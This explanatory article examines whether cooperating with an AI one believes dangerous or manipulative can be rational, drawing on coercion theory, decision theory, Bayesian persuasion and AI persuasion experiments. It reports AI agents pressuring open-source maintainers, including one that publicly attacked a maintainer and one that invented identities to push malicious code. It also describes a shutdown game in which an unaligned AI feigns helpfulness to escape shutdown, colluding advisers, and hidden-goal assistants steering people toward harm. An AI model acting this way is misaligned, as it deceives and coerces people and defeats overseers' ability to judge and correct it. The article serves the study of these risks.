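# Is it rational to cooperate with an AI system one believes to be dangerous or manipulative?

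## What does it mean to cooperate with an AI one believes dangerous or manipulative?

An AI system may ask for something such as access, money, approval or silence from a person who already believes that it is dangerous or that it chooses its words for their effect. Whether it can still be rational to do what the system asks is a question for ethics and for decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Philosophers developed most of the tools for answering it before AI existed, to analyze dealings with robbers, salesmen, doctors and slave owners.

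Suppose a volunteer maintains open-source software, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. An AI agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision, submits a change. The maintainer suspects that the change hides something harmful and that the agent will write whatever gets the change accepted. She can merge the code into the project or reject it. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) recounts a similar case from February 2026, in which an agent publicly attacked a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, for rejecting its code.

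The agent might argue that the change fixes a bug and present a test as proof. It could threaten to publish a post about the maintainer's incompetence that night if the maintainer rejects the change. It could offer to clear the project's backlog of bug reports in exchange for merging it. Or it could say that resistance is useless because the code will be in the project by Friday regardless.

The agent uses all four moves to get the same act from the maintainer. Compliance means doing what the AI asks for any reason, so a maintainer complies whether she merges the code because the argument convinced her or because she is afraid. Resignation means ceasing to resist because one expects resistance to fail. It can occur without compliance, as when a maintainer despairs and stops reviewing code altogether, and so merges nothing. Cooperation is a looser, everyday word. Whether it is rational depends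 on which of the four moves the agent has made, because each gives the maintainer a different kind of reason and something different to check.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

The modern analysis of threats starts from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a somewhat simplified version with six conditions. P coerces Q if (1) P aims to keep Q from doing some act; (2) P communicates a claim to Q; (3) the claim is that P will make doing the act turn out worse for Q than not doing it; (4) Q finds the claim credible; (5) Q does not do the act; and (6) part of Q's reason for not doing it is to make the announced consequence less likely. In the maintainer's case, the act is rejecting the code. If she rejects it anyway, then on Nozick's analysis the agent has threatened her but has not coerced her. Some later writers object to this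 because whether she was coerced may then depend only on her mood that day.

Threats and offers are both conditional proposals in which P will bring about some consequence if and only if Q does a certain thing. A robber could say "your money or your life", and so could a company selling a life-saving drug. Telling threats from offers requires a baseline, which is what would have happened if nobody had made the proposal. A threat leaves Q worse off than the baseline if Q refuses, while an offer leaves Q better off if Q accepts and no worse off if Q refuses.

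A proposal is a threat if the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline, and otherwise it is an offer. The robber is making a threat, because a passer-by who keeps her wallet normally comes to no harm. A customer who declines a holiday package normally gets no free holiday, so the salesman is only making an offer. Some proposals mix the two, as when the agent promises to clear the backlog if she merges and to publish the post if she does not. These count as threats, because refusing leaves her worse off than if the agent had said nothing.

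The agent's declaration that resistance is useless fits neither definition because it is unconditional. The agent says the code will go in whether the maintainer merges or rejects it, and attaches no penalty to refusing and no reward to agreeing. The declaration is a forecast, so the maintainer has to ask whether it is true and, if it is, whether resistance could still achieve anything.

This works as long as everyone agrees on the baseline. Nozick described it as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and "expected" can mean either what one predicts or what one may rightly demand. In his best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can predict, since refusing only brings the beating he would have received anyway, but it is a threat if the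 baseline is what morality requires, since nobody should be beating him at all.

Nozick's remedy was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the slave owner's proposal a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses a contrasting case, in which a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. Morality would have him supply no drug, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so Nozick uses that as the baseline and counts the new demand as a threat. Preference cannot set the baseline in every case, though. Most workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, but that does not make it coercive to warn them that shirkers will lose their jobs.

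The plain counterfactual (what would have happened without the proposal) is useful to someone deciding what to do because it shows how much worse off refusing would make them. By that measure, the slave owner makes an offer. This accurately describes the slave's position that morning, though it describes the owner's conduct poorly. Whether the proposer had any right to his bargaining position is a separate moral question.

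The counterfactual needs careful handling when the proposer created the problem it proposes to end. Suppose the agent has flooded the project with junk reports every night for a month, and now proposes to stop if the maintainer merges its code. If it would have kept flooding the project even without making the proposal, the proposal is an offer. If it began the flood to gain bargaining power, the flood is part of the proposal, and the agent is threatening her, because there would have been no junk reports without the plan to make the proposal.

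Harry Frankfurt raised a different objection to Nozick's baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they had come to expect, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt instead proposed a "subtraction baseline", which is the situation that would remain without the proposer's intervention. The same difficulty arises with an AI that has fixed bugs for free all year and now asks for access to the servers in return. If the baseline is simply what would otherwise have happened, whether the AI is making a threat or an offer depends on whether it would have kept working for free.

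A threat also does not amount to coercion unless it leaves the person no reasonable choice but to give in, according to Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats as the current standard. How bad the threat must be depends on the demand. A threatened beating may be bad enough to meet this condition when the demand is to sign a contract, but hardly when it is to commit murder.

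### Manipulation

Rational persuasion is influence by honest reasons and evidence that the listener can assess. When the agent argues for its code, it may be persuading rationally or manipulating, and philosophers disagree about where the difference lies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat manipulation either as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

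Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. Taken literally, though, this definition excludes nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation, because a guilt trip or an exaggerated sales pitch still leaves its target deliberating. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more loosely as hidden influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This covers framing effects and misdirection but fits nagging poorly, since a teenager nagging for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer also did so in public. A still looser definition that counts every non-rational influence includes too much, such as graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking.

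On the trickery account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* ranks as the most influential, the manipulator tries to get the target into a faulty state of mind. In Robert Noggle's 1996 version, the fault may lie in a belief, a desire or an emotion, as with a false belief or unwarranted guilt. The model case is Shakespeare's Iago, who feeds Othello false suspicions. Emotional blackmail is harder for the account to explain, because someone who sincerely threatens to end a friendship unless he gets his way may have induced no false belief or misplaced feeling in his friend.

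The pressure account easily covers that friend's case. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient does not take a drug. The patient is still unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation, their term for influence that falls between persuasion and force. But pure misdirection, such as drawing attention away from the one line of code that matters, puts no pressure on anybody. Most writers in this group therefore claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

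One response is to join the accounts with an "or", as Joel Rudinow did in 1978. Manipulation is then influence that works by deceiving the listener, exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning, or applying pressure short of coercion. This definition covers the cases that each single account misses, which is most of what a person trying to recognise manipulation needs from it. It is less satisfying as theory because it does not explain what a lie and a sulk have in common. Noggle (2025) proposes that both induce a mistake, with pressure leading people to act against their own better judgement. Critics doubt that yielding to pressure always involves such a lapse. Their doubt seems fair, since the patient who wants a good relationship with his doctor may be choosing sensibly when he yields.

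Michael Klenk (2022) holds that a manipulator influences people negligently, disregarding whether the method shows them any reason to do what the manipulator wants. This view is particularly useful for AI because an observer can apply it without settling whether a system intends to deceive. A system that produces whatever wording gets agreement, regardless of whether the wording reveals a good reason to agree, comes close to what Klenk describes, even when the wording is true.

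### Two beliefs that come apart

People often call an AI both dangerous and manipulative, but these are different claims. A dangerous AI is able to do harm and might do it. A manipulative AI chooses its words for their effect on the listener, whether or not they are true.

An AI can be dangerous or manipulative without being both. A misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with those of the people it deals with, might state its demands and intentions with complete accuracy. Manipulation need not harm its target. For example, a teacher might manipulate a student into taking a course that later opens up a career. Danger and manipulation can also occur together. The *Incident Report* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute describes an agent that, in the institute's July 2026 tests, invented several identities to press a real maintainer into approving malicious code.

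If the maintainer believes the agent is dangerous, she asks what the code could reach once merged and what the agent could do to her if she refused. She limits both where she can, for instance by running the code only on an isolated machine. She can do this without judging whether the agent is honest. If she believes it is manipulative, she gives its assurances less weight, or none, and looks for evidence it didn't help produce, such as her own reading of the code or the view of a colleague she knows.

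The two beliefs can have opposite effects on how credible a threat seems. Nozick's fourth condition was that the threat be credible. Believing the agent is dangerous gives a maintainer more reason to think it could carry out the threat. But if the maintainer also believes it is manipulative, the threat is weaker evidence that it will, since a bluff would read the same. A maintainer who holds both beliefs has to judge the threat by the agent's access and record, and should give little weight to the wording. Someone who doesn't separate the two beliefs tends either to dismiss a real threat because the agent is manipulative or to believe a bluff because the agent is dangerous.

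### Expected utility, and two ways of judging an act

Decision theorists usually compare options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging sound code is worth 10 to the project, merging code with a hidden back door is worth −200, and rejecting the change is worth 0. If the maintainer puts the chance of a back door at 10 percent, merging has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so she should reject the change. At 1 percent, it has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 200 = 7.9, so she should merge it. The break-even point is just under 5 percent.

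The 200 in this calculation represents the size of the possible harm. The agent's manipulativeness instead affects whether she should lower her estimate from 10 percent to 1 percent when it says the code is clean.

Expected utility theory leaves open what one evaluates when making a choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. The two usually recommend the same choice.

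Causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw the player taking both. CDT recommends taking both, since the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. FDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because the prediction depended on the same procedure the player is now using to decide. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, players who take one box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000. Defenders of CDT accept these figures but reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people.

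An AI might predict a person's choices roughly as the predictor predicts the player's. For example, an agent might study how maintainers respond and send threats only to those it expects to yield. Once a threat has arrived, a maintainer following causal decision theory (CDT) considers what merging or rejecting will cause from then on. If she follows functional decision theory (FDT), she considers which way of answering such threats does best overall, because the agent's forecast of her answer helped determine whether it threatened her at all.

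Followers of CDT can get some of the same benefit through precommitment, which means binding themselves in advance to a later act, whatever they may then prefer. A project rule is a mild form of precommitment. The Shamblog explains that Matplotlib requires any new code to have a human who can demonstrate an understanding of the changes. Such a rule may be good ex ante, before anyone knows which submissions will arrive, but look wasteful ex post, once it has kept out a harmless change.

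The theories disagree about predictions the AI has already made when the person chooses, so how much the disagreement matters in practice depends on how well the AI can predict that particular person. They do not disagree over reputation alone. If rejecting this agent's code today discourages other agents tomorrow, CDT counts that like any other effect of the act.

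## Can a rational person be moved by an adviser known to manipulate?

Economists have found that an adviser can change the mind of a person who reasons without mistakes, even when she knows what it wants and that it arranged the evidence to get it. Whether listening leaves her better off than ignoring the adviser depends mainly on what stops it from lying and how much she knows about the evidence it left out.

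Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to change what somebody does: altering her incentives, making an act easier for her, and giving her information. Threats and offers alter incentives. Persuasion, as economists use the word, changes what she believes about the consequences of each choice without changing the consequences themselves.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is 0.5 or more. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by assumption she does what the prosecutor prefers.) Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3.

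The prosecutor chooses how to investigate: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result honestly. The judge knows which investigation he chose and that he chose it to get as many convictions as possible. She updates her belief using Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits all 1,000, and with a perfect one, she convicts only the 300 who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 300 of the 700 innocent ones. Exactly half of the 600 defendants with a "guilty" result are guilty, so the judge convicts all 600. She acquits the other 400, who are certainly innocent.

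| Investigation | Convicted | Guilty but acquitted | Innocent but convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 600 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The judge gets 70 percent of her verdicts right with or without the prosecutor's test. She responds correctly to real evidence, but only the prosecutor benefits, because the test replaces 300 wrongful acquittals with 300 wrongful convictions.

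He cannot raise the conviction rate any further. If his test also flagged 4/7 of the innocent, only 300 of the 700 people with a "guilty" result would be guilty, which is 43 percent, and the judge would acquit everybody. Under Bayes's rule, her beliefs after the test must average to her belief before it, which here is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The highest possible conviction rate is therefore her starting belief divided by the belief at which she convicts, or 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 percent.

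Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of the example hold much more widely. A listener who takes the action the speaker likes least is certain that it is the right one, while a listener who does what the speaker wants is usually indifferent between that action and another. So when an adviser controls the evidence, a result against its interests is more trustworthy than one that supports them.

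The open-source maintainer can face the same situation. With the invented figures used earlier (a gain of 10 from sound code, a loss of 200 from a back door, and a back door in one submission in ten), she should merge only if she is at least 95.2 percent sure that the code is clean. Suppose the agent chooses the project's security scan, and the results go straight to her. Its best choice is a scan that passes all clean code and 45 percent of the code with back doors. Out of 1,000 submissions, 945 pass and she merges them. The 900 clean ones gain her 9,000 and the 45 with back doors lose her 9,000, so her total is zero, the same as if she had rejected everything.

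Neither the agent nor the prosecutor has deceived anyone here, exploited a mistake in reasoning or applied pressure. Even an adviser with a record of manipulation may have to persuade with honest evidence if the rules allow nothing else, and that evidence should be judged on its merits. The prosecutor might still count as manipulative under Klenk's account of manipulation as negligent influence, since he would have picked a worse test if it had convicted more people.

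### How the listener can keep some of the benefit

The judge gains nothing because she is willing to convict when the probability of guilt is 0.5, and the prosecutor chooses a test that raises it to exactly that level. If she could bind herself in advance to convict only at a probability of at least 0.9, a prosecutor who still wanted as many convictions as possible would have to choose a much better test, one that flags all 300 guilty defendants and only 33 innocent ones. She would then convict 333 people and get 967 of 1,000 verdicts right.

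Precommitment is useful here because the stricter standard helps her only if the prosecutor believes she will keep to it. She will be tempted to drop it whenever a result of 0.6 arrives, because convicting is then the better bet. A written project rule that code must pass a scan with a very low miss rate serves as the maintainer's precommitment, provided she doesn't make exceptions.

A speaker who misjudges the listener's standard can fail to persuade at all. Robertson reworks the example with a loss-averse judge, one who feels a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The prosecutor can still benefit even if she is highly loss-averse, but if he underestimates how loss-averse she is, persuasion becomes impossible. Similarly, a prosecutor who designed his test for a judge with a threshold of 0.5 would fail with a judge whose threshold was 0.6, since she would acquit everybody. Keeping one's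 standard private may therefore help against an adviser that tailors its evidence, because the adviser has to allow for error by giving stronger evidence than it thinks the listener requires, which benefits the listener.

Having more information of one's own does not reliably protect against manipulation. Kolotilin (2011) studies a listener who has private evidence in addition to what the speaker discloses, and finds that more precise private evidence can leave her worse off. The speaker changes what he discloses in response, and a better-informed listener can be easier to influence. She still does at least as well as she would on her private evidence alone, since she could always ignore what he discloses.

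### What binds the speaker

The prosecutor's success depends on the assumptions that he is bound to a test whose workings the judge knows and that she updates correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow give cases in which the first is roughly true. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused. Major journals will consider a medical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A soft drink maker that runs a public taste test lets everybody see the design and the outcome. A scan that the project itself runs on every submission would also qualify, but an AI agent's assurance in a chat window would not, because the agent could report something other than what it found.

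An unbound speaker, who can say anything, is no more dangerous than a bound one to a listener who updates correctly. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the bound speaker in their model gains at least as much as a speaker could through any other form of communication, so 60 percent is the most that any prosecutor could get from this judge by talking. Greater intelligence or eloquence would not raise the figure. This limit depends on the speaker being unable to pay or threaten her, and on her making no mistakes.

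Frechette (2017), presenting experiments on such models, sorts them by whether the speaker is committed in advance and whether the listener can verify the speaker's claims. Models with neither commitment nor verification are called cheap talk, and those with verification but no commitment are called disclosure.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a claim that the speaker can make without penalty and the listener cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982, *Strategic Information Transmission*) analyzed how much such talk can convey when the speaker knows something the listener needs to know, but the two prefer somewhat different decisions. They found that the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. On their assumptions, talk can convey more when the two parties' interests are closer.

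*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) includes a simple version in which each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the decision and the one it prefers. For an AI example, suppose an agent reports how much of a computing budget a job needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The owner wants to grant exactly what the job needs, while the agent wants 0.1 more.

The agent can't credibly report exactly how much its job needs. If the owner believes its reports, an agent whose job needs 0.5 will report 0.6, and if she learns to subtract 0.1, it will report 0.7. But the agent can credibly report whether its job is small, needing less than 0.3, or large. The owner then grants the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for a small job and 0.65 for a large one. An agent whose job needs exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both grants, so it gains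 nothing by misreporting. Agents with smaller jobs prefer the small grant, and agents with larger jobs prefer the large one. Reports could distinguish three ranges if the agent wanted only 0.05 extra, but none if it wanted 0.25 extra or more.

The listener can also always ignore the talk, and the speaker, knowing this, can say anything. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, where "equilibrium" means that each side is doing its best given what the other does. When the two sides' interests are directly opposed, no equilibrium leaves either side better off than babbling does.

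The maintainer is in a worse position than the owner with the computing budget. If the agent wants its code merged whether or not the code is clean, its interests don't overlap with hers. Suppose a phrase such as "I have checked this for security problems" made her more willing to merge. An agent with a back door to hide would use the phrase as readily as one without. Once she takes this into account, the phrase should leave her estimate at 10 percent.

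Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible because it is cheap. Wolitzky's notes give an example of credible talk from a speaker who only wants a sale. A seller has two goods, and the buyer, who will buy at most one, is equally likely to value each at any amount between 0 and 1. The seller doesn't care which she buys, so he can credibly tell her which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also makes the buyer better off. An AI agent that offers two patches might likewise be worth believing about which is better, but only if it has no hidden reason to prefer one. Wolitzky points out that the result may be fragile, because even a slight preference for one good could come to determine what the seller says.

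Consulting a second adviser can help. In another of Wolitzky's examples, two advisers both know the truth, and one decision is the worst for both of them whatever the truth is. The listener announces that she will take that decision if their reports differ, so neither adviser can gain by lying while the other tells the truth. The maintainer could ask two agents about the code and reject it if they disagree. But if both agents want it merged, they would do better by agreeing to call it clean, so the method is weak against two copies of one system or any two systems that can coordinate.

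An AI's good behavior can be as uninformative as what it says. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, describe a "shutdown game" in which an AI is equally likely to be aligned with its human overseer's preferences or not, and only the AI knows which. The AI chooses whether to help humans, and the overseer then chooses whether to shut it down. An unaligned AI loses 1 point by helping and gains 1 by not helping. It also gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if it is shut down. If the overseer shuts down only the AIs that don't help, an unaligned AI gives up 2 points by helping but gains 20 by avoiding shutdown. Both kinds of AI therefore help, and the overseer can't learn which kind she has from seeing it help.

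In their study of biased experts, Chung and Harbaugh found that most of their human subjects showed a limited aversion to lying. A listener who believes that an AI is manipulative has no good reason to assume it shares this aversion. Chung and Harbaugh also report that making an expert's incentives transparent can improve communication but does not necessarily make the advice unbiased.

### Claims the listener can check

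When an adviser's claims can be verified, a listener can draw conclusions from what he withholds. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who can report or conceal any of several pieces of data about his product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. If communication is costless and the buyer can detect that he is withholding something, she does best to adopt what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever he withholds is very unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

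Suppose an agent has run a security scan that gives a whole-number score from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and can either publish the score or keep quiet. If the maintainer took silence to mean an average score of 5.5, every agent with a 6 or more would publish. Silence would then mean a score from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so agents with a 4 or 5 would publish too. That would leave scores from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so agents with a 3 would publish. Agents with a 2 would follow, because the average would then be 1.5. By the end of this process, which economists call unravelling, only an agent with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing.

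An adviser's motives matter much less here than in cheap talk. Even if the agent cares only about having its code merged, the maintainer can get the full truth from it without trusting it, as long as she can check the scores and assumes any missing score is the worst possible.

Unravelling stops early if the agent may have no score to publish. Suppose half of all agents never ran the scan, and no one can tell which. Agents that scored 1 to 4 can then stay silent and pass as unscanned. Silent agents average about 4.6, so only agents that scored 5 or more publish. The maintainer can prevent this by running the scan herself or requiring it for submission.

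Harbaugh and To note that firms and individuals often leave good news unmentioned, and suggest that listeners may take boasting itself as a bad sign. So when a test result is missing, a person has reason to ask for it before concluding that the code is bad.

### Evidence that is true but selected

An adviser that cannot lie can still choose which truths to show. To discount such evidence, the listener has to ask how likely she would have been to see it if the claim it supports were false, which depends on how the adviser collected and chose it.

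Suppose the agent shows the maintainer three real approvals from independent reviewers. Reviewers approve clean code 80 percent of the time and code with a back door 40 percent of the time. Before seeing the approvals, she thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that the code is clean, and she needs to be at least 95.2 percent sure of that to merge it.

If the agent asked only three reviewers, each approval is twice as likely for clean code as for code with a back door. Together the approvals multiply the odds that the code is clean by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which makes them 72 to 1. She should be 98.6 percent sure that the code is clean, and should merge it.

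Now suppose the agent asked ten reviewers and always shows three approvals if it gets at least three. Clean code gets three or more approvals almost every time, and code with a back door gets them 83 percent of the time. Seeing three approvals therefore multiplies the odds that the code is clean by only about 1.2. She should be 91.5 percent sure that it is clean, so she should reject it, even though she sees the same three documents.

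A third possibility is that the agent asked ten reviewers and would have shown every approval it received, so seven did not approve. Each missing approval is three times as likely if the code has a back door, which makes the odds about 30 to 1 that it has one. Seeing only three approvals is then strong evidence that the code is dangerous.

The maintainer therefore needs to know how many reviewers the agent asked. If she can't find out, she can assume it asked as many as it easily could, which may be hundreds. Or she can choose the reviewers herself, so that the agent can't select among them.

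### Listeners who make mistakes

All of these results concern a listener who updates correctly. At worst, she gains nothing from listening. If she updates incorrectly, she can end up much worse off for having listened, even if the adviser never says anything false.

In the prosecutor example, suppose the judge believes that the prosecutor's tests flag innocent people half as often as they really do. He can then choose a test that flags 600 of the 700 innocent defendants, because she will think that it flags only 300. She convicts 900 people out of 1,000 and gets 400 verdicts right, compared with 700 if she had ignored him. If she takes every "guilty" result at face value, he can use a test that always returns "guilty", and she gets 300 right. Even an underestimate of one tenth brings her down to 667. Any underestimate can leave her worse off than ignoring him, because even a judge who makes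 no mistakes gains nothing from the test he chooses.

Neglecting selection leads to losses in the same way. Suppose a maintainer treats every set of three approvals as though the agent had asked only three reviewers, when it had asked ten. She merges nearly all of the clean code and 83 percent of the code with back doors. She expects to gain about 7 points from each merge but loses about 7.7 points per submission.

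*Coarse Thinking and Persuasion* (Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2008) models a different mistake, in which listeners sort situations into broad categories and draw the same inferences throughout a category. A speaker can exploit this with a message that would be informative in one situation but is uninformative in the current one. Confident technical detail might work this way. It is a fair sign of competence in a human colleague, who finds it hard to produce, but a poor one in a language model, which produces it easily.

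The adviser may not know what kind of listener it faces. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) models a financial adviser whose client may understand the adviser's motives more or less well. In the computing budget example, an owner who grants whatever the agent requests loses 0.1 on every job. An owner who knows that requests run 0.1 too high can subtract the excess, as long as the agent keeps setting its requests for the trusting owners. An AI that can tell from a conversation which kind of owner it is dealing with can use a different strategy for each.

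Even a careful listener may not know enough to do the calculation. An economist's post on the forum LessWrong, also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, connects Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to worries about persuasive AI. One doubt raised in the discussion there is whether anyone could list all the relevant states of the world in most real cases. If the adviser knows of possibilities the listener has never thought of, she cannot say how likely its evidence would be under each of them. It takes experiments to find out how far real people fall short of the ideal when an AI addresses them.

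Blanket distrust would not protect the maintainer from manipulation. If she always did the opposite of what the agent recommended, it could get its code merged by advising her to reject it. To keep the agent from steering her decision, she would have to ignore its advice entirely and lose any useful information it contains.

A strict standard protects her with less sacrifice. Suppose the judge who committed to convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9 wrongly believes that the prosecutor's tests flag innocent people half as often as they actually do. The prosecutor can then get 67 innocent people convicted instead of 33, but she still reaches the right verdict in 933 of 1,000 cases.

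## How do people behave when an AI persuades or pressures them?

In experiments since 2025, AI systems have changed people's opinions, purchases and donations, mostly among people who had not been warned what the system was trying to do. Revealing its aim halved the effect in one experiment but made little difference in two others. There is much less evidence about how people respond to threats from an AI, because the tests described below used fictional people or other AI systems as targets.

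### Persuasion without a warning

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with the persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

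Relative to that group, ordinary people acting as persuaders raised agreement by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, who chose the topics themselves and prepared for about eight hours, raised it by 8.3 points. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

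The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI systems to a similar length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. This limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants thought the persuader had lied.

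The careful listener in the economic models would respond differently. She would consider how many claims a fast writer could have found for the other side, so a thirtieth claim she couldn't check would barely move her. But the participants had less information than she does. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI, and didn't ask them to guess.

When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop is less reassuring for one-off decisions, such as whether to merge a piece of code, because people make them before the effect fades. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children right after the conversation. Compared with a control conversation, an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers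 raised it by about 7 pence.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested AI assistants that steered people towards options that were bad for them. The 233 participants discussed imagined decisions about either money or emotional problems with an assistant. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants had a neutral assistant, and others had one with a hidden goal.

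In the money scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4 percent of cases with the hidden-goal assistant and 28.3 percent with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 percent.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3 and 12.8 percent. A third assistant, which had a hidden goal and a list of psychological strategies, had about the same effect as the one with only the hidden goal.

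Few of these participants seem to have suspected anything. In the money scenarios, 87 percent of those with the hidden-goal assistant called it helpful. Without being asked, 13 percent of that group mentioned signs of ulterior motives, as did 29 percent of those whose assistant also had the list of strategies. Participants gave this feedback afterwards, so it does not show what they suspected while deciding. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people may take more care with their own money.

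*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) added small real stakes and a much larger sample, testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy or getting people to put more of an investment into a risky fund. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favored one side.

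On policy questions, both versions of the model strengthened or reversed more opinions than the cards did, and got more people to agree to sign a petition. The two versions did not differ significantly, although 30.3 percent of the openly manipulative version's responses contained manipulative cues, compared with 8.8 percent of the other's. On investments, the openly manipulative version did better at strengthening a view people already leaned towards, but not at reversing one. The results on health were mixed, and the other version strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. So a person who watches for manipulative language may miss much of an AI's influence, at least on policy questions.

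### What warnings change

If people yield to an AI because they don't know its aim, then telling them should help. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this by asking 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to buy from a real catalog. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the titles at random to promote. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether the system had favored any books, and which ones.

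| What the participant used | Chose a promoted book | Average accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed promoted books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that argued for promoted books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

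Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent was small enough to be due to chance. Most people who knew the chatbot would promote some books, and could see which ones, still took one of them.

It isn't clear that participants who saw the warning were wrong to choose promoted books. These books were a random sample, so on average they were as good as the rest, and a reader who liked the description of one lost little by choosing it. But the warning may not have fully registered. The researchers offered each participant $1 in place of the book, then explained the experiment and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, both among those who had seen the warning and among those who had not.

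A more specific warning had a larger effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy with facts and evidence, without revealing that it aimed to persuade. One group got no notice, a second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

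The chatbot raised support by 12.6 points in the group with no notice, 13.1 points in the group with the label, and 6.3 points in the group that read the instructions. The label probably failed because it told people nothing new, since at least 98 percent of every group knew they had talked to an AI. Those who read the instructions reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they didn't cut it short.

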